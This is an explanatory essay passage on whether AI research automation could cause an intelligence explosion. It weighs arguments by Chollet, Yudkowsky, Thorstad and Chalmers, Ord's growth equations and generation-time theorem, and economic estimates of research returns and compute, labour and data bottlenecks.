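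None of these methods beats guessing across all possible sequences, but almost all of those sequences are patternless. The real world is full of patterns, so some methods work in many more real situations than others. Yudkowsky's example was that people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, an environment evolution never prepared them for.

This disposes of the theorem but not of Kelly's objection, because one mind may be more general than another in some ways and less in others. Researchers can give people a single score partly because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Nobody knows whether the same abilities would go together in a machine. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) proposed defining intelligence without reference to humans, as the capacity for "efficient cross-domain optimization", or achieving one's aims in many areas without using many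 resources. This definition still does not rank two systems that excel in different areas.

Chalmers had a better answer, which removed intelligence from the argument. Suppose some ability G, such as programming, is self-amplifying, so that a system with more of it can build systems with proportionately more still. If people can build a system that exceeds their own G, then G will explode unless something prevents it. Other abilities that people care about will also rise if they depend on G, or if systems with high G can build separate systems that have them. Kelly could accept this version and still hold that intelligence has many dimensions. Its conclusion is more modest, however, because an explosion in programming ability might bring great progress in mathematics and very little in politics.

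### Minds, environments and culture

Chollet also argued that a brain is only one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. He wrote that children who grow up in the wild never acquire language or other human behaviour. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have known one language of perhaps 5,000 words and never learned to read. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world today. He concluded that nobody can raise intelligence indefinitely by improving the brain alone, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not make a whole factory faster.

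The history of technology gives this argument some support. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", the ability to solve problems with tools and other artefacts. Human brains have changed little since the last ice age, so almost all the difference between a stone axe and a space rocket comes from techne.

Yudkowsky answered that evolution did not select for brains that develop without culture, because human children nearly always grow up among other humans. The fate of an isolated child therefore shows that human brains need culture, but not how much culture any possible mind would need or how long it would take to absorb it. He also thought that the range of human ability is weak evidence about how far ability could extend beyond it, because even Newton and von Neumann had brains of about normal size, running at normal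 speed, with the same basic parts as everyone else's.

He supported the last point with genetics. If a new mental ability needed ten separate genes, each present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten. Natural selection could hardly favour such a rare combination, so complex abilities become common one piece at a time, and people differ only in details. This explains why no human has been vastly more intelligent than all others, but not how hard it would be for engineers to build something vastly more intelligent than humans.

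The comparison with an isolated child is also weaker for AI models, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of the culture that the child lacked. Chollet's objection is stronger for knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the manual skill of an experienced laboratory technician, and for facts that only new experiments can reveal.

His other argument from culture was that no individual could build a human-level AI; only a civilisation could, through the work of countless people over a long time. He expected that a single AI system likewise could not build one smarter than itself. Yudkowsky objected that a single agent can outdo a crowd. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who played together against him, discussing their moves online with help from four strong players. The crowd had thousands of times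 as much brain tissue as Kasparov, but its members could exchange ideas only through slow human language.

One chess game is weak evidence about research, where teams divide the work in ways that a chess position does not allow. Chollet's comparison is open to a different objection, because if intelligence is mostly collective, as he believes, machines could form a collective too. A company that owns one capable AI system can run thousands of copies, which can share results far faster than people can.

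Chollet also claimed that brains had never been a significant bottleneck in AI design. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster but had only computers to work with and could run no new physical experiments. He guessed that progress might speed up fiftyfold instead of a thousandfold, because some work would have to wait for computations to finish. No data support this guess, and a shortage of computing power could make the speedup much smaller, but it is hard to believe that faster thinking would make no difference.

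### Exponential inputs, linear results

Thorstad accepted, for the sake of argument, that machines can have general intelligence and may come close to the human level. But he denied that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond that of people. He considered this an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually stop any kind of growth.

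He also questioned how much intelligence extra computing power buys. In a 2022 survey he cited, Neil Thompson and colleagues examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, developers had used exponentially more computing power but obtained only linear gains. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially. Thorstad invited his opponents to name any plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially.

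The survey behind Thorstad's chess and Go examples used the Elo scale, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent has expected odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by ten each time. The same record shows linear growth in rating and exponential growth in odds. The growth in Thorstad's objection is thus linear partly because of the choice of scale, though this does not prove that intelligence has grown exponentially.

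Eleven years before Thorstad's paper appeared, Yudkowsky considered a very similar argument, that most problems require exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI system working on itself would soon stall. He replied that human evolution did not work that way. The brains of human ancestors grew only about fourfold over five million years, while their mental abilities increased enormously, and von Neumann did not need a brain even twice the average size. Yudkowsky inferred that most of the gain came from better algorithms in the brain, which an AI system might also find without waiting for more hardware.

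This is a good answer to anyone who thinks only hardware matters. It is less effective against Thorstad, who also expects better algorithms to become harder to find. For AI, the dispute is therefore about whether algorithmic ideas run out faster than the systems looking for them improve.

### Intelligence and the ability to design

Even a large increase in intelligence would not lead to further increases unless it made a system better at designing AI. Chalmers defended this connection by arguing that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. A 10% increase in ability might therefore lead to much more than a 10% improvement in the next system.

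Thorstad found two faults in this. It considers only one moment at the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high through dozens of generations. It also conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was, yet they could not have done what he did.

The second fault matters little if the argument is about design ability instead of intelligence. But the example of Turing no longer fits that version, because his machines could not design anything and so are not evidence of how design ability passes from one generation to the next. It is also odd to call the difference between Turing and an average person small when we judge that difference by what each of them designed.

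Chalmers needs a case in which designers improve a system that can itself design, then measure how much better its successors are. No such case existed in 2010. AI companies can now look for one in their own work, because they use their models to help develop the next ones.

### From apes to humans

With no such case available, Yudkowsky turned to human evolution for evidence of how hard it is to improve a mind. Natural selection, which works without foresight, turned ape brains into human ones. If each improvement had been much harder than the last, later stages should have taken far longer than earlier ones. He saw no sign of this. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens*, for example, did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus*, an earlier ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*.

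Yudkowsky also based an argument on the growth of the brain. A human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same thinking with 19%. If further thinking had little survival value, natural selection would favor the lower energy use and the brain would shrink. If the benefit of further thinking outweighed the energy it required, the brain would grow instead, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to buy so many lamps that they spend more on light than before. Because the brains of human ancestors grew, Yudkowsky concluded that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more valuable. The fossils do not show how much more valuable. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so selection for size alone was probably weak in recent times.

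Much of the human advantage might instead have come from steps that can't be repeated, such as acquiring language, which lets people pass on what they learn. Humans also far outnumber chimpanzees. Yudkowsky replied that individual ability matters too, since chimpanzees that could share their skills perfectly would probably still never understand linear algebra. He also suggested that humans may have only just begun to communicate well, compared with machines that could copy complete skills to one another. Printing brought another large gain long after speech and writing, which suggests that the sharing of knowledge didn't improve in a single step.

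His evidence is relevant to Bostrom's recalcitrance but has little bearing on Chalmers's proportionality thesis. Natural selection, rather than early humans themselves, shaped the brains of their descendants, and its methods did not improve as those brains became more intelligent. Yudkowsky argued that growth would be faster if the mind were improving itself. That follows only if a human-level mind is good enough at mind design to make real progress, and the fossil record cannot show whether it is.

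The fossil record may also mislead because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study it. Observers would find that evolution had produced intelligence on their planet even if that had required enormous luck. Yudkowsky listed this as a bias to correct for. It also weakens Chalmers's claim that engineers should be able to repeat what evolution did.

### Programs that taught themselves to play Go

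Game-playing programs provide a feedback loop that researchers can watch from start to finish. DeepMind's original AlphaGo learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started in 2017 with only the rules of Go and played against itself. Its neural network, a program made up of many simple connected units, picked out promising moves. A search then calculated several moves ahead and usually found better ones. Training adjusted the network to pick those moves, which made the next search stronger. Within three days the program was far better than any human.

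Yudkowsky used this result against Chollet to argue that machines are not bound by the limits of human performance, since no person could reinvent the whole theory of Go alone and then beat the champions. He added that human civilisation also learned without an outside teacher. He saw no strong reason why a more general system could not overtake people in scientific reasoning by similar means.

AlphaGo Zero had a self-amplifying ability of roughly the kind Chalmers described, since better play produced better training games, which led to better play. But its ability did not explode. Its rating rose steeply at first and then much more slowly, and DeepMind used a larger network and 40 days of training to reach the highest level. The loop improved the program's play but not its learning algorithm, which DeepMind's engineers had written. A network of fixed size has limited capacity, and each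 further improvement was harder to find. The program might have escaped these limits by redesigning its algorithm, but learning to play Go did not teach it to write algorithms.

Its ability also stayed narrow, and the trained network could not play chess. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one general learning algorithm, but it needed separate training for each game. Another advantage Go has over most research is that a computer can play millions of games and score each one almost instantly. Mathematics comes close when a program can check every step of a proof, but a new drug has to be tested in living bodies.

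Protein folding shows how much such a specialised ability can achieve. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting the structures of single proteins, without improving its own design. Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario of an intelligence explosion had treated protein structure prediction as a milestone for an AI system that had already improved itself many times.

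## When a feedback loop speeds up, fades or runs to infinity

AlphaGo Zero's training loop kept running, but each gain became harder to achieve than the last. Other loops might speed up instead. The outcome depends on how a system's present ability affects the rate at which it improves, which researchers often describe with one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the system's ability, t is time and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, r, determines how much faster A grows when A is larger. If A doubles, its growth per year rises by 41% when r is 0.5, doubles when r is 1 and quadruples when r is 2. Economists estimate r for AI from research inputs, such as staff and computing power, and the resulting progress.

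### Growth at different exponents

Suppose A starts at 1 and at first grows at 10% a year, compounded continuously. Its later course depends entirely on r.

| r | A after 50 years | A after 100 years | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 11 | Never |
| 0.5 | 12 | 36 | Never |
| 1 | 148 | 22,026 | Never |
| 1.01 | 169 | 37,649 | Year 1,000 |
| 1.1 | 1,024 | – | Year 100 |
| 2 | – | – | Year 10 |

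When r is below 1, A keeps growing but its percentage growth rate falls. With r at 0.5, the rate drops below 3% by year 50. When r is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the rate rises as A grows, and A reaches infinity at a finite date (singular growth). The 1960 population equation had an exponent of about 2.

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) wrote that he was surprised when an exponent of 2 produced an infinity. He then found that every exponent above 1 produces one, and that moving the exponent closer to 1 only postpones it.

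A tiny error in r can therefore change the long-run forecast completely. After 50 years, the curves for r = 1 and r = 1.01 differ by only 14%, and measurements of AI progress are far too rough to distinguish them. Within a century, however, the difference hardly matters, because A grows more than 20,000-fold on both curves.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), went beyond powers of A and studied the more general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. The time A needs for a small increase is the size of that increase divided by f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(A). Growth is singular if this integral is finite, because A then reaches infinity in a finite time. Otherwise, A never reaches infinity.

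Doubling times illustrate the test. If f(A) is A² and A starts at 1, successive doublings take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, for a total of one year. If f(A) is A, every doubling takes 0.69 years, so the total grows without limit.

The function A log A lies between these cases. If A starts at 2, successive doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years. The doubling times keep shrinking, so growth is super-exponential, but they shrink too slowly for their sum to be finite, so A is never infinite at any finite time. This is double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. After 6.9 years, A has doubled 999 times and has 302 digits. If the logarithm is squared, A reaches infinity in about 1.4 years.

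Ray Kurzweil favoured the A log A form in an exchange with Moravec and Vinge. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil thought that the internet's value to each of its n users grows with log n, so its total value grows as n log n. Ord suggests that the output of a group of AI researchers could similarly grow as A log A if each one becomes slightly more productive as their number grows.

Kurzweil doubted that growth could be any faster, because he found infinite information implausible. Some economists have rejected exponents above 1 for a similar reason. Sandberg objected that predicting an impossible infinity is not enough reason to discard an equation, because it can describe growth accurately for a limited period and break down later. The 1960 population equation supports his objection, since it stayed accurate for three decades.

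Rising percentage growth rates are also weaker evidence of singular growth than they look. Suppose a measure of AI ability grows 10% in one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, growth is super-exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. The integral depends on f(A) at every level, however high, so measurements over a limited range cannot show whether growth will reach infinity unless researchers assume a form for f. Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

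### Why the length of each step matters

These equations treat feedback as continuous, but real loops run in steps. A company must finish training a model before that model can help build the next one. Ord compares this with a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps too short for most listeners to notice, whereas a step in AI development can take months or years.

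Suppose each trip around a loop takes one year and adds A² to A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. The continuous version of this equation reaches infinity after one year, but the stepwise version always stays finite. This is true however large each step is, because only a finite number of steps fit into any period and each adds a finite amount. It remains true if the trips get faster, as long as the time each one takes never falls below some minimum above zero.

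Doubling times can hide this limit. In the fifth year of the example, A doubles almost eleven times, or about once every five weeks, although a trip around the loop still takes a year. The doubling time can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Ord therefore suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

If trips can vary in length, singular growth becomes possible again. Ord's theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the loop meets two conditions:

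- **Zeno condition:** the lengths of all the trips add up to a finite time.
- **Boundlessness condition:** the gains from all the trips add up to infinity.

If the times have no finite total, the loop can complete only a finite number of trips before any given date. If the gains have a finite total, A stays below a fixed level even after infinitely many trips. If the times have a finite total and the gains do not, the loop completes infinitely many trips before a certain date, and A passes every finite level by then.

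If the trips around a loop shorten too slowly, growth is not singular, however large the gain from each trip. Suppose successive trips take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. These times add up to infinity, so the loop fails the Zeno condition. If A starts at 1 and each trip multiplies it by 2^A, A has 620 digits after four trips, which take about two years, but it still does not reach infinity in a finite time.

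Suppose instead that the nth trip takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds 1/n to A. The gains shrink but still add up to infinity, and all the trips fit into about 100.6 years. A therefore reaches infinity in a finite time, even though it has gained only about 460 one year before the end. A person living through both processes would find the one without a singularity far more dramatic.

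### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop whose cycles quickly get shorter. At the time, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every four years. He assumed that the pace of this improvement was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once the world had as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time would fall to two years. Cheaper computers would then let people buy still more artificial scientists, which would make computers cheaper even faster.

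In his equations, this community becomes infinite in a finite time at any steady rate of spending. If one year's budget could buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human community had, it would take about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that budget it would take about 11 years, and with a hundredth, about 21. Spending makes so little difference because most of the growth comes from the falling price of computers.

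Ord reduces the model to a simpler loop. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the artificial researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes 2 years, the next ones take 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on. The loop completes infinitely many doublings in 4 years, which satisfies both conditions of the theorem.

Suppose, however, that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to switch to a new chip. The fourth doubling reaches this limit, and by the end of year 4 computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed doubles four times a year, a sixteenfold annual increase. After ten years they are 537 million times as fast as at the start, whereas one doubling every two years would have made them only 32 times as fast.

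Solomonoff's loop also requires that the same amount of research always doubles computer performance. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) started from a similar assumption, that every addition to knowledge multiplies computing power. For instance, one discovery might halve the computation an algorithm needs, and another might double the number of components on a chip. He then judged this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to its effect.

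He therefore tried weaker assumptions. If computing power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, because people build more computers and each one is also more powerful, growth reaches infinity in a finite time. Ord restates this in terms of machine generations. If machines of the nth generation work n² times as fast as the first, successive generations take 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 of the original time. With a first generation of two years, the loop reaches infinity in about 3.3 years. If machines of the nth generation are only n times as fast, ten generations take 5.9 years, a hundred take 10.4, and the total has no limit. To reach infinity in a finite time, speed must rise slightly more than in proportion to the number of generations, but it does not have to double each time.

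Hanson (1999), in *Re*, a message to a discussion list, quoted Hal Finney's objection that knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the "friction" of coordinating more and more computers. Diminishing returns do not always prevent an infinity, though. In Moravec's model with squared knowledge, growth still becomes infinite in a finite time as long as doubling computing power speeds up discovery by more than 41%. Finney was right that Moravec had simply assumed proportionality, but neither man offered a measurement of how much a doubling adds to the speed of discovery.

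### What A measures

The equations work for any growing quantity, so their results mean little until someone specifies what A stands for. Thorstad requires any singularity hypothesis to name the quantity that will grow, and he chooses general intelligence. Solomonoff's equations track the size of a research community and the price of computing. A huge number of researchers at roughly human level is not the same as one enormously intelligent mind, though they might eventually build one.

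If A is intelligence, r depends on the choice of scale, as Bostrom's recalcitrance did. Suppose A grows with an exponent of 1.5. Its square root then grows with an exponent of 2, although the machines are the same. If A grows double-exponentially, its logarithm grows only exponentially. But if A becomes infinite on some date, its square root and logarithm do too. The choice between such scales can therefore change whether growth looks super-exponential, but not whether it is singular.

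An infinity on other scales can also have a modest meaning. Engineers measure reliability by the average time between failures. A system that fails once in 100 tasks is 99% reliable, and one that fails once in a million is 99.9999% reliable. An infinite time between failures means only that reliability has reached 100%. Similarly, the equations that Karl Schwarzschild published for a black hole in 1916 contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, which physicists later traced to the choice of coordinates.

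Ord sees the same weakness in the time horizon, a popular measure of AI ability published by the research organisation METR. The time horizon is an estimate of how long a task a model can complete with a given chance of success, where the task's length is measured in human working time. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer work that METR tests, but the model could still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new.

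A could also stand for how efficiently AI systems use compute. Efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence, but rapid gains in it need not improve every skill. Much recent training depends on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers. Greater efficiency might let developers train a model on far more of these tasks while it improved little at work that no program can mark.

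Counting artificial researchers avoids the problem of defining intelligence, but it leaves open how much research they do together. Solomonoff suspected that a machine with n times the capacity would do much more than n times the research, because its parts could share information far better than human scientists can. Finney's friction would have the opposite effect. A small difference between these effects could determine whether r is above or below 1.

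### Where the growth would stop

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to level off, possibly long before it reaches the limits of intelligence. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world, could not predict every chaotic system, and could lose a game in which its opponent had a large enough advantage. Sandberg points out that even if a civilisation spread at the speed of light, the volume of space it could reach would grow only with the cube of time, so its supply of energy, matter and other physical resources could not grow exponentially for ever.

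Several obstacles could stop growth much earlier. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best possible algorithm. Training data may lack knowledge that people have never put into words. The first system might also have some defect it cannot overcome. An explosion could therefore end at any of several very different levels, and writers who assume it must produce a perfectly rational machine overlook these possible limits.

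A minimum generation time would limit how fast growth happens, but not the level it finally reaches. An AI system can rewrite some of the software around it in seconds, but developing a better way to train models takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord argues that the fastest loops improve only a small part of AI development and would soon run out of gains if everything else stayed the same. *Three types of intelligence explosion* predicts that people will automate the software loop first and chip production last, which would leave the slowest loop at human speed for the longest time.

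Ord thinks growth might then pass through several phases. Suppose each trip raises A by 50%, the first takes a year, and AI makes each one 10% shorter than the last. Infinitely many trips would fit into ten years. If no trip can take less than a month, however, the loop reaches this minimum after a little more than nine years. By then, growth has sped up from 50% a year to roughly 130-fold a year. It stays exponential at this rate until A approaches a ceiling and the curve flattens. For the first nine years, the curve is the same as it would be without the minimum, so nobody could tell from it alone that A would not become infinite in year ten.

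Progress can become hard to manage even if the curve keeps its shape. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of human-paced AI progress every year. Solomonoff took the infinity in his equations as a sign that they would break down, but still thought it very likely that the research community would grow at least a hundredfold in about eleven years. He asked readers to imagine that relativity, quantum mechanics, aeroplanes, space rockets, fusion bombs, lasers and computers had all appeared in a single year. This comparison assumes that a hundred times as many researchers would make discoveries a hundred times as fast. Experiments that take a fixed time would slow them down, but even at a tenth of that speed they would make a century of discoveries in a decade.

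## The economics of AI systems doing AI research

In the software loop, better training algorithms produce a more capable model from the same compute, and that model helps people find better algorithms. Economists estimate the growth exponent of this loop by treating research as production, with researchers and computers as inputs and new ideas as the output.

### Jones's equation

In Kremer's model, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population, however advanced the technology already is. Paul Romer won a Nobel Prize in 2018 for a growth model with a similar prediction about researchers. As Ritter (2026) explains in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?*, postwar American data contradict it, because research expanded while productivity growth fell. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation that allows for this:

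dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a given capability. L is research labour, δ is a constant, and the exponents λ and β represent two obstacles.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the work researchers duplicate and the time they spend coordinating. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52%. The exponent β accounts for ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by 29% every time A doubles.

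λ is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and everything else is held constant. If λ is 0.6, increasing the number of researchers by 1% produces about 0.6% more progress.

With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth exponent is 1 − β, so the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, δL^λ/A^β, falls as A rises whenever β is above 0. The rate stays constant only if the workforce L grows fast enough for L^λ to rise as fast as A^β. Efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. This ratio is the return to research, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that comes with a 1% increase in research effort.

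### Replacing human labour with AI labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour they supply is the compute that runs them, C, multiplied by their efficiency, so L = CA. Ord notes that Solomonoff and Moravec had made essentially the same substitution decades earlier. Jones's equation becomes:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If compute is fixed, the growth exponent r is therefore 1 + λ − β. Each gain in efficiency makes the next one harder to find, which subtracts β, but it also enlarges the AI workforce, which adds λ. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which makes r greater than 1. Some papers instead use r for the ratio λ/β, which has the same threshold of 1 but is otherwise a different number.

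For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then λ/β is 1.2 and r is 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last, or about 93% as long. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take 7.5 years and raise efficiency about a thousandfold, and the eleventh takes six months. If the two values are swapped, λ/β is 0.83 and r is 0.9, so each doubling takes about 107% as long as the last. If the first doubling again takes a year, ten doublings take 13.9 years and the eleventh takes two years.

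The substitution leaves out a difference between training a model and running one. A measures the compute needed for training, while the size of the AI workforce depends on the compute needed to run each worker. The two often fall together, since a smaller model that does the same job takes less compute to train and to run, but some better training methods don't change the compute needed to run the model.

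Ord also points out that the equation describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI workers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since real AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. It is a lower bound only if labour is the only constraint on the research.

The value of λ may differ between people and machines. Copies of one model can share results quickly, but they may also have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the writer Ramez Naam compares experiments on groups of AI agents with the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion. He finds that extra agents solve many problems faster, but that their ability to solve harder problems soon levels off. If λ were only 0.3 for machines and β were 0.5, each doubling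 would take 15% longer than the last. Naam concedes that he had few experiments, and his extrapolation to a billion agents goes far beyond them.

### Measuring how fast ideas become harder to find

Thorstad's figure for Moore's law, an eighteenfold rise in research effort, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists. The figure actually implies a high return to research.

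Research effort that rises eighteenfold over 43 years grows at about 7% a year, and transistor density that doubles every two years grows at about 35% a year, both compounded continuously. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a return to research for chips of about 5. If chips had done all the research on better chips, progress would have accelerated sharply, even though each doubling needed more work than the last. For the US economy as a whole, the study's estimates imply a return of only about 0.3. Falling research productivity shows that β is above 0, but not that it is greater than λ.

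Experts also disagree about why research productivity has fallen. Many economists think discoveries have become harder to make, but Ritter writes that the White House's science office seems to blame federal funding agencies and universities. If those institutions are the cause, the slowdown in American science is weak evidence about β at an AI company.

Software is a closer comparison. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated λ/β at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision, with wide margins of error. After considering similar evidence, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that once AI automates AI research, feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns and make progress much faster.

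Davidson and Thomas Houlden then estimated the size of the effect in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assumed that λ/β lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, and that software can improve only up to a ceiling. They guessed that automated research had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress.

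The assumed range for λ/β runs from well below 1 to well above it, so it includes both feedback loops that fade and loops that speed up. The historical data may also make the return look too high. In computer vision, the compute available for experiments grew along with the number of researchers. An estimate based only on the number of researchers therefore attributes to them some gains that came from better computers, and those gains would not continue if compute were fixed.

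### Bottlenecks in labour and compute

A bottleneck is an input that other inputs cannot replace, so a shortage of it limits the whole process. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The historian Alex Wellerstein calculated that the Los Alamos laboratory, where the famous physicists worked, accounted for 4% of the project's cost, while 80% went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Even with thousands more physicists at Los Alamos, the project would still have needed those plants.

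People could be the bottleneck in AI research if machines cannot do every part of the work. *What if we could automate invention?* (New Things Under the Sun, 2022) explains a model by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which growth accelerates only if invention is fully automated. If people must still do some sufficiently important part, growth remains steady.

If AI instantly completed 90% of the work on a research project and people did the other 10% at their usual speed, the project would take a tenth as long. Making the AI better at its share of the work would not shorten the project further. If people did only 1% of the work, the limit would be a hundredfold speed-up. Incomplete automation can therefore bring a huge gain, but the gain stops growing unless AI takes over more of the remaining work. The last part to be automated might be what AI researchers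 call taste, the judgement of which ideas are worth trying.

Compute for experiments is another possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Nearly all the rest went to experiments.

How much a fixed supply of compute would limit research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and compute are equally important at the start, and AI labour grows without limit while compute stays fixed. In the formula economists usually use, research output can at most double if the elasticity is 0.5 and can grow at most sixteenfold if it is 0.8. Output can grow without limit if the elasticity is 1 or more.

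*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute at four AI companies from how they changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. One version of the model gave about 2.6, which would mean that compute is no bottleneck. Another version, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models, gave about zero, which would mean that extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra compute.

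The disagreement is about whether small experiments can substitute for full-size ones. Companies can run far more small experiments than they could ten years ago, but the number of full-size experiments has risen much less because the largest models have grown too. Cunningham and colleagues call the two estimates inconclusive and suggest that companies could settle the matter by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

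Tom Davidson had already answered the general objection that limited compute would prevent a software intelligence explosion in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). He argued that more efficient algorithms let researchers run more experiments with the same compute, and that better researchers can choose more promising experiments and learn more from small ones. Full-size experiments would also stop growing if training compute were fixed, which supports his case. But the company could still run only a limited number of full-size experiments, and nobody has measured how much a superhuman researcher could learn from each.

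A shortage of training compute could be harder to avoid, because some algorithms help only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates by Hans Gundlach and others that algorithmic efficiency in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, has grown 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. They show how this could stop the loop with an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing.

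The pattern may have an explanation that is less damaging to the case for the software loop. Researchers knew that compute was growing rapidly, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find other kinds. Companies might also get around the limit on compute by using revenue from better AI to buy more. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this economic loop in its model.

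### Whether data will run out

AI capability also depends on training data. Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better designs did (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*).

Patel takes this as evidence against a data bottleneck, although it seems to support one. The datasets had improved mainly because researchers learned to filter text better and generate synthetic text, and AI systems could do that work too. His evidence covers only public datasets for pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering this data better brings a one-time gain. They think companies may be able to keep increasing the supply of data for later stages of training, partly by having AI help design practice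 tasks.

Cindy Wu objected to Patel on social media that most of the difficulty lies in defining the right measure of success, because models learn to exploit a poor one. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as how accurately a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. These are useful tests of learning ability, but they don't measure a model's judgement in work whose results take years to appear.

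### Narrow capabilities and growth spurts

The software loop needs only the abilities that help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capabilities, which contribute to AI research, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones do not, most likely in work that a computer can check quickly, such as programming and much of mathematics.

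Patel expects improvements in AI research to spread from one task to others. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented for translation but also works well for generating text and images. He says GPT-6 is far better than GPT-3 at almost everything, though it still cannot edit his videos. If automated research produced as much progress in one year as there was between those two models, he thinks the resulting systems would be about as general as people.

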